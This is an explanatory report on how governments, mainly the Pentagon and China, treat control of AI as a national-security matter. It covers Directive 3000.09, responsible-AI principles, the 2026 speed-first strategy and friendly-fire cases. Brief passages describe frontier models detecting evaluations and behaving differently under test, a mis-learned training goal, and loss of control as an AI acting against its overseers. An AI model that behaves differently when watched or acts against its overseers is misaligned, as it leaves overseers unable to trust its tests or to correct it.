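# Government policies that treat control of AI as a national security interest

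## What do governments mean by keeping AI under control, and why would they want it?

Governments that buy artificial intelligence, regulate it or use it in combat have written rules about keeping it under control. Armed forces set conditions for weapons that choose their own targets, regulators set conditions for chatbots, and the American and Chinese presidents have affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain with humans. "Control" means different things in these texts, and governments' reasons for wanting it are mostly military and political.

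One Pentagon policy seems to demand control of AI and another seems to give some of it up, but both could hold at once. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, the secretary told senior staff that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which is roughly how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intended. Under both policies, a missile battery could wait for an officer's approval while the language model that helped plan the strike follows its instructions only loosely.

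### Five senses of one word

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom establish what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A general, a software company and a ruling party can therefore disagree about whether the same system is under control without any of them being wrong. Official texts use "control", or closely related words, in at least five senses.

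Governments often use "control" to mean that a system reliably does what its makers specified in the conditions it will meet. The Department of Defense adopted a reliability principle in 2020 that requires every AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it does what its users need under realistic conditions.

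Human authority over the use of force is separate from reliability, since a perfectly reliable weapon might leave nobody any decision to make. The directive's phrase about human judgment concerns this authority, but it does not require a "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the Pentagon may approve such weapons.

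In a third sense, control means the state's authority over companies and users. The January 2026 strategy gave Pentagon officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military application. This shifts control from the developer to the Pentagon. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services extend state authority to what the public reads by forbidding content that incites the subversion of state power.

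Control can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and basic software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The concern is China's reliance on other countries for advanced chips. Later in the speech Xi also asked for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". This is a separate demand, because a computer made entirely from Chinese parts could still run a model that nobody can steer.

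The last meaning of control is preventing a capable model from acting against its overseers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes this problem, called "loss of control", in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, also covers loss-of-control risk assessment, under a separate heading from ordinary system evaluations.

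### Frontier models, alignment and loss of control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so they cannot fully predict what a model will do.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or legitimate overseers intend, including where they cannot check its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, gives a simple example of how this can fail. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training perfectly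 but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

Controllability is the ability of the people in charge to direct, limit, correct and stop a system. It is distinct from alignment, since a badly aligned model may remain controllable if its overseers catch its mistakes and can switch it off. A model with no off switch would cause no trouble if it were well aligned, but its makers could not shut it down if they had misjudged it. Controllability and alignment also require different tests. A missile cannot detect that it is being tested, but frontier models now regularly detect evaluations, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

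Writers define "loss of control" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It treats the everyday misbehavior of today's systems as a reliability problem. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term much more broadly, so that even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts. That paper also describes a three-step scale from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The first step is "deviation", where the harm falls short of national consequences, the second is damage that is severe and hard to contain, and the third is permanent damage. A usable definition between these extremes is that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it,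 which excludes a chatbot that insults a customer and is patched the same afternoon.

### One weapon, five verdicts

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system is a useful example because it can fire automatically and has been used in combat. In semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the skies are far more cluttered.

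In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system worked against missiles but did not reliably distinguish them from friendly aircraft, which flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The board blamed automation in part, along with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and the poor links between air defense units. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, but that other systems might have prevented it had they worked.

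Operators had formal authority because they could halt any engagement, but the F-18 case shows how little that could mean in practice. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready caused them to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thinks was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

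The other senses of control are easier to apply here. No supplier had a say in how the Army used the weapon. Independence varied by country. The United States had its own design, while the four coalition partners that brought 22 fire units to the war relied on an American one. The question of a machine acting against its overseers hardly arises, because the software applying its rules to bad data is enough to explain the deaths.

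### Why a state would pay for control

Even a government that cares only about its own people has reason to want most of this, because friendly fire kills them. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success but still recommended more operator oversight and control, partly because it expected future wars to be harder. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a more recent case, in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both pilots ejected safely. People also misidentify aircraft without automation, but automation leaves them less time to notice the mistake.

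Escalation is a larger version of the same fear. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a weapon hits a rival's warship this way, the state that fired it may end up in a war its leaders did not choose. The directive lists this danger alongside interference by "unauthorized parties", which governments want to prevent because an enemy who can take over a weapon gains the use of it.

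Governments also want control over AI because commanders may not use a weapon they don't trust. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off against ordinary aircraft and other targets, because the mode handled ambiguous situations badly. After the 1991 Gulf War, in Hawley's account, the Army made the opposite mistake and trusted the mode far too much. An armed force that knows where its systems fail can use them up to that point, which is valuable to it whatever it thinks about AI safety.

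For a ruling party, the threat may be domestic. Censors cannot review in advance what a chatbot tells millions of people, and if police or soldiers depend on AI, whoever controls it has power over the state. Democratic governments have a milder form of the concern. The "any lawful use" clause reflects a ministry's wish to have its own lawyers, rather than a private firm, decide which operations it can carry out.

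All of these motives have limits. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly excludes the near-perfect safety of never engaging a target. A state that wants control in order to win will give up some of it if it believes that delay would make it lose. The January 2026 sentence about imperfect alignment is an example of this trade-off, and by itself it does not show that the Pentagon has stopped caring whether its weapons work.

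### How to weigh the evidence

The harder a commitment to control AI is for a state to make and to reverse, the stronger the evidence that the state is serious. Officials talk a great deal about controlling AI, but speeches and readouts are the weakest evidence. In rising order of weight, they are followed by joint statements, internal directives, statutes, money and staff, and delay or lost capability that the state accepts for the sake of control.

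A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting, and the other side may not have agreed to it. Official summaries of speeches, such as Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks to the Politburo, should be read with the same caution. These texts show which words leaders want officials to repeat, but they aren't binding. No court or inspector enforces a joint statement either, but it carries somewhat more weight because two governments had to accept the same words and either would be somewhat embarrassed to drop them.

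Internal directives assign work to named officials and can stop a weapons program, but the institution that writes them can also suspend them. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, and the January 2026 strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Directives also bind only the department that issues them. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the 2023 directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones abroad. One sign that an internal order is being adopted is that lower commands copy it, as a later Navy strategy did with the preference for speed, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

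The board cannot override a statute, which is the main reason to rank statutes higher. A statute's contents still matter. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes how the committee versions of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directed the secretary to integrate commercial AI as well as to develop governance frameworks and set up teams for model oversight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on a committee vote, which binds nobody until Congress enacts the text.

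Money and staff come next, because a legal duty to test AI has little effect without people to do the testing. Safety institutes must divide limited resources among many risks, so South Korea's decision to include loss of control in its institute's mandate is some evidence that it takes the risk seriously, though the number of people working on it would be stronger evidence.

Delay and lost capability are the hardest evidence to fake that a government wants control, but an analyst has to check the reason for them, since weapons programs also slip for lack of money or because the technology fails. The Army did accept delay for the sake of control when it put Patriot launchers on standby in the middle of a war, responding more slowly to incoming missiles in exchange for a second look before firing. Trench Art's newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports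 a broader step, a bar on fully automatic launcher modes. The Army could tolerate a slower response when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but it might have refused to under a heavy missile attack. The episode is good evidence that commanders wanted human authority over that weapon, but it has no bearing on whether they would delay a frontier model to make sure it was aligned.

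## What does US policy on autonomous weapons require?

The Pentagon's rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase about human judgment. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012, amended it in May 2017 to change only office titles and references, and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Pentagon directives come up for renewal every ten years, and Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the policy, told reporters that this schedule prompted the 2023 release, according to Breaking Defense.

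Since 2012, the policy's stated purpose has been to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. These failures include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy tampering with the supply chain and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The aim is a weapon that hits what its commander meant it to hit while an enemy is trying to fool it. The policy does not aim to limit the number of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy prohibits neither developing nor using them.

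### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks for

The directive's requirement is about how weapons are designed, and it does not fix when commanders and operators exercise their judgment. A commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles are in it, and release a weapon that will search there for targets for an hour. That decision is human judgment over the use of force, even though the commander made it before the weapon had found anything. The Congressional Research Service says the directive requires human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" a weapon will be employed, but not manual control. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon.

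The directive's definitions show that the phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. If every shot needed a person's approval, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the procedure for approving such weapons would be pointless. Only semi-autonomous weapons keep a person in the loop in this sense, because they may engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The directive also recognizes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets while a person watches and can stop them.

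### Testing, and what a weapon must do at its limits

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification and validation, then realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior nobody designed into the weapon. Testing continues after the first operational trials. If an update changes how the weapon moves between operating states, such as searching and firing, the whole system may need more trials. For weapons that use AI, engineers must show before fielding that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

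The 2012 text was stricter about software changes. After any change, it required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether the update has broken something. The 2023 text calls for "appropriate" checks and leaves more to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office needs resources to do this, and the Pentagon proposed cutting them by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association.

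A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 directive included the time limit, and the 2023 version added the geographic limit and other constraints.

The rules on lost communications have become looser, or at least less explicit. The 2012 text barred a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned craft from choosing targets that no authorized person had selected when its communications link broke. The 2023 text omits this rule. Its definitions still provide some protection, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, which would normally need senior approval. But a weapon already approved to operate autonomously may continue within its limits after losing contact. If it can no longer keep to those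 limits, it must get input from an operator or, if it cannot reach one, end the engagement.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need personal approval from senior officials twice, in addition to going through the Pentagon's normal weapons acquisition process.

1. The military service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether an exemption applies. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of Pentagon staff that the 2023 directive set up. Acquisition rules are supposed to make it put any claim to an exemption on file, before formal development and again before fielding.
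2. Before formal development begins, three people must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
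3. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They now look for results rather than plans, including realistic tests, training for operators, a way to monitor the weapon in service and a completed legal review.
4. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer fits, the service has to go through both reviews again.

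This procedure does not cover early research. Breaking Defense noted that in 2023 this included even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which was still experimental.

The 2023 text made it slightly easier to request the deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need. The 2012 version listed three officials, joined by "and", who might request one. The list now has four, joined by "or". The 2012 version also barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, so the drafters may have thought the exception redundant.

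Four kinds of weapon don't need senior approval. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they target equipment and not people. Since 2023, supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vessels have been exempt on the same condition. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt.

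### Two invented weapons

Suppose the Army builds a gun turret to protect an air base from swarms of drones. In automatic mode, the turret finds and shoots down whatever is coming in, while a soldier at a headquarters 40 kilometers away watches a screen and can stop it. The turret is an autonomous weapon, but it needs no senior approval because it is supervised, defends a staffed base, targets equipment, and is used against the kind of attack the exemption describes. The soldier can be that far away because the 2023 text extends the exemption to networked defenses whose weapons are not at the base. The exemption would no longer apply if the Army wanted the turret to fire on people climbing the fence. Even with the exemption, the Army has to test the turret, train its crews and obtain a legal review.

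Breaking Defense interprets the networked exemption as allowing such a weapon to keep firing after the network fails, with nobody on site to supervise it. The policy's text leaves some doubt about that, because an operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and operators who have lost their connection cannot. A strict senior reviewer could require a fallback, but exempt weapons skip senior review. Patriot's automatic mode falls under the same exemption, so the policy's most demanding check does not apply to the sort of automation that contributed to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. The argument for the exemption is that a base under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

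Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that flies to a square of desert 20 kilometers on a side, circles for two hours and attacks any mobile missile launcher its software recognizes. No exemption applies, because nobody has selected a particular launcher, the drone isn't defending anything, and its attacks are lethal. At the first review, the three officials would want to know what keeps the drone inside the square and how it accounts for the risk of mistaking a fuel truck for a launcher. By the second, they would need evidence from trials, including some against an opponent who uses decoys. If the Air Force later wanted to send the drone over a city, it would probably have to start the review process again.

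This drone would not need the review if the Air Force meant to use it slightly differently. If an officer picked out one launcher on a screen and the drone only homed in on it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, provided it had no autonomous mode. The airframe, camera and recognition software could be almost identical. The classification depends on what the Pentagon intends the weapon to do, which is harder for an outsider to check than what it can do. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

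In comments to Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, makes a similar point about the exemption for defending drones. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon to defend itself without senior approval, and almost any shot fired in enemy territory might count as defense. The cannon may target only equipment, but this limit protects people less than it seems to because enemy tanks usually have crews.

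### The critics and the drafters

Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's clinic, objects that the directive bans nothing. The group wants to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon allows both if senior officials approve them. Horowitz also said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The US government defends that choice by arguing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, according to the Congressional Research Service.

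Other objections are about wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered several of them at a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023. In the 2012 policy, tests were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while in the 2023 version they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" of it. Human Rights Watch reads this as a weakening, though the new wording may also be more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure how a complicated weapon will behave in a war. The group also noted that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout. The official replied that the Pentagon's style guide forbids "shall", which a footnote in the group's review confirms.

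The 2023 text dropped the word "control". The 2012 text warned of failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to unauthorized parties "interfering" with a weapon. According to the official, the drafters removed "control" for technical accuracy and because it had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". American diplomats had objected to the word for years in international talks on autonomous weapons, where many other governments want a treaty requiring meaningful human control. Both versions address the danger that an enemy might take over the weapon, not that a machine might resist its own operators.

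The two sides also disagree about the new definition of an unintended engagement. It used to mean force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets and now means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out civilians who are harmed when a weapon hits the right target, for example when it destroys infrastructure they depend on. The official said the intention was to broaden the term. Both have a point, because firing at a friendly aircraft and missing now counts, which it didn't before, but indirect harm to civilians counts only if it reaches "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase that appears in both versions.

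Human Rights Watch's complaint that nobody has defined "appropriate" is harder to answer. Leaving the word undefined allows flexibility, which is sensible in a rule that covers both torpedoes and missile defenses, but it also means outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

### What is known of the reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no program had met the conditions for a review or those that did had received waivers. Since then the Pentagon has said less. Officials declined to discuss individual weapons at the January 2023 briefing, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether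 the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

There is therefore no public case of a waiver, or of a weapon that the reviewers approved, refused or sent back. A refusal would be good evidence that the Pentagon will give up a capability for the sake of control. As far as outsiders can tell, the directive has only required some paperwork and testing. The prospect of review may still have led program managers to drop risky designs early, or to keep a person in the loop so that they could avoid it, but there is no public record of such decisions.

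Some specialists thought the 2023 rewrite would speed up development. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they could now see what they had to do to get a weapon approved. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agreed that the old text had required a review without explaining how to start one.

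Congress now receives more information than the public does. The Congressional Research Service lists three recent laws. One requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change. Another requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third, from the defense act for fiscal year 2026, requires notice of waivers. None of these laws requires the review itself.

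### What the directive leaves out, and the school in Minab

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, however autonomous, or to unarmed platforms. It also leaves out mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions an operator steers by hand. In 2023 the drafters also excluded autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This exclusion may matter most for AI, because much of what armed forces now do with AI is find targets and help people decide what to attack.

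The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows why. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that US forces used Maven, AI-enabled targeting software from the American company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

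The role that software played in the deaths is disputed, though the deaths themselves are not. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That claim is weaker than a finding that the software worked, and nobody outside the government can test it until the Pentagon publishes what it knows. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A supplier that can't tell whether its model contributed to a strike can't learn much from that strike about how the model fails.

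If Amodei is right that a person made the decision, and the officials are right that the intelligence was out of date, then a human was in the loop and the weapon may have hit exactly the building that somebody chose. The failure would have been in the information that person had, or in the time they had to question it. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each depends on how many teams worked in parallel. Fifty teams would have had about 70 minutes per target, and five teams about seven. An investigator would want to know how many people checked the targets, what they could see about the age of the intelligence, and whether anyone could stop a strike after a warning.

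When the system is a weapon, the directive requires its data sources to be transparent to, and auditable by, the people who rely on them. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in data inputs that could cause failures. These rules did not apply to the targeting software. If they had, an analyst might at least have had a right to know how old a picture was.

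The rules in Directive 3000.09 probably did not apply to Maven. Software that recommends targets and leaves people to decide on the attack looks like one of the systems "that are not weapon systems". It could arguably be a semi-autonomous weapon, because that definition includes systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for ranking targets already selected. But the definition begins with the words "weapon system", so the software would have to count as part of one. Even then, semi-autonomous weapons need testing but not senior approval, so no under secretary had to approve Maven under the directive on either reading. The law of war still applies to strikes that people plan with Maven, and so do the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, in more general terms.

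### Where the directive stands in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, an order on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The stated aims include ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the revision could radically change the American approach. Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to put speed first in a January memorandum.

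Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable a week later in a letter to Hegseth, for almost entirely military reasons (Gallego 2026). He argued that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally that suffered such an incident might restrict American bases or overflights on its territory. An adversary who knew this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. He also asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations, which the current directive barely addresses.

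The deadline passed in September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon has meanwhile advanced its plans for using such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance on setting up a new command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

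Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the existing review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its operation, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new repository would collect failures and near misses. The hypothetical drone over the desert might not satisfy the rule on intervention if an enemy jammed its radio, depending on whether a timer that ends the mission counts as a method of termination. The bill would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text,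 which came largely from a Democratic proposal.

In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act, which Congress had not passed by early December. Until Congress passes the act, the Pentagon can change the senior review requirement on its own authority, as long as it tells the defense committees within 30 days.

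## What did the Pentagon promise about responsible AI, and what changed in 2026?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. For the US military's other uses of AI, from counting aircraft in satellite images to drafting staff papers, the Pentagon's broadest promises are five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months developing them. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* calls a competitive advantage in AI "essential to our national security" and gives this as a reason to adopt the principles.

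The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* defines "responsible" to mean that people use judgment and care and stay answerable for what AI does. "Equitable" means taking steps against unintended bias, and "traceable" means that the staff involved understand the technology and can audit its data and design. The other two principles, "reliable" and "governable", are about control.

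The reliability principle requires AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them. This requirement suits a program that counts aircraft in images, because its use is easy to define and testers can run it on thousands of images for which they already know the correct count. The principle is much harder to apply to a chatbot that three million military and civilian staff can ask about anything.

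Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that ...". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, emphasized the off switch when he explained the principle to reporters, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. But an off switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem. Operators can see on the screen when a program starts labeling clouds as aircraft, whereas an intelligence summary doesn't show them that a language model left out an important doubt. The principle doesn't specify who should watch for problems, how quickly they must react, or whether a person or another program should switch the system off.

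The published text includes no penalty for ignoring the principles and no test for whether they have been met. DW's *US military adopts 'ethical' AI guidelines* (2020) reported that some observers suspected "a bit of an ethics-washing project".

### An unfinished system

The Pentagon answered that suspicion with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in 2022. It was meant to build the principles into testing, purchasing and training. The document called responsible AI a "force multiplier", as quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's paper on how the services buy AI. Hicks also rejected the idea that an ethical review before purchase or a final check before fielding would be enough. Buyers would have to consider how a system might fail when writing its requirements, and testers would have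 to keep looking for failures after it was in use.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. Courtney argues that the resulting gaps persisted in 2026. The Air Force has the most structured method, a guidebook it wrote with MIT, but the guidebook is optional and program offices use it unevenly. A stricter Pentagon test manual from 2024 requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model may do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

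Even so, each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine failures for use on ship turbines, its testers would start over, and they would not even have to read the Air Force's results. When Pete Hegseth became secretary, the Pentagon had good principles and a serious plan, but its processes for applying them were uneven and slow.

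### What Hegseth ordered in January 2026

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, which sets out the Department of War's AI strategy, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Its most concrete order requires the chief digital and AI officer to arrange with suppliers for the Pentagon to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion".

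The Pentagon is far from a 30-day pace. Software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network, and Courtney reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. The Army often needs a separate authorization for each setting, so approval for an office network may not cover a laptop in the field. To reach 30 days, officials could test models before their public release, accept one another's approvals, or check less. Hegseth asks for faster mutual acceptance of approvals, which would remove some duplicate work. He also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and tells them to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war".

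The Barrier Removal Board can waive internal rules that delay projects, and senior officials will receive monthly figures on how fast the leading projects deploy. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The public text doesn't require a comparable count of failures, although a classified annex might.

The memorandum also redefines "responsible AI", under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires models to be free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Both requirements are complaints about what suppliers do. The passage doesn't mention detecting unintended behavior or switching a system off, which "governable" covered. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*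 notes that the document doesn't mention ethical use.

The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that "any lawful use" terms would conflict with common commercial safety guardrails, and that some companies might need a separate product for the Pentagon.

### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Hegseth's sentence about accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment" has attracted a good deal of attention, but it may not be about AI alignment. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he uses the same word to describe consistency between policy documents. His orders are "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan, and existing guidance must be changed so that it "aligns with" his directives. The sentence could therefore mean that offices should go ahead before all of them agree.

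The technical meaning is still more likely, because by 2026 "alignment" was a common term among the memorandum's audience, people who work on AI. But Hegseth uses it loosely, treating alignment as a matter of degree, like the accuracy of a rifle, and as something a commander can partly give up to save time. That is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes ignores formatting instructions. Researchers worry more about models whose faults their overseers cannot see, and in that case nobody knows how imperfect the alignment is. Weighing one risk against another requires some estimate of both, and the memorandum doesn't call for one. One of its seven leading projects would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a bad estimate could do serious harm.

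### Which safeguards are left

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, and the law of war and the Constitution still apply. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law three weeks before the memorandum, added to those statutes. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on the security and governance of AI. According to Courtney, the policy must address threats such as tampering with a model, manipulating it with malicious prompts, and attacks through the supply chain. The act also requires that a team for assessing AI models be set up by June 2026. The team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use.

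These legal limits matter more under an "any lawful use" policy because they become the only limits on how the Pentagon uses AI. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, for example, so such a policy would not rule them out.

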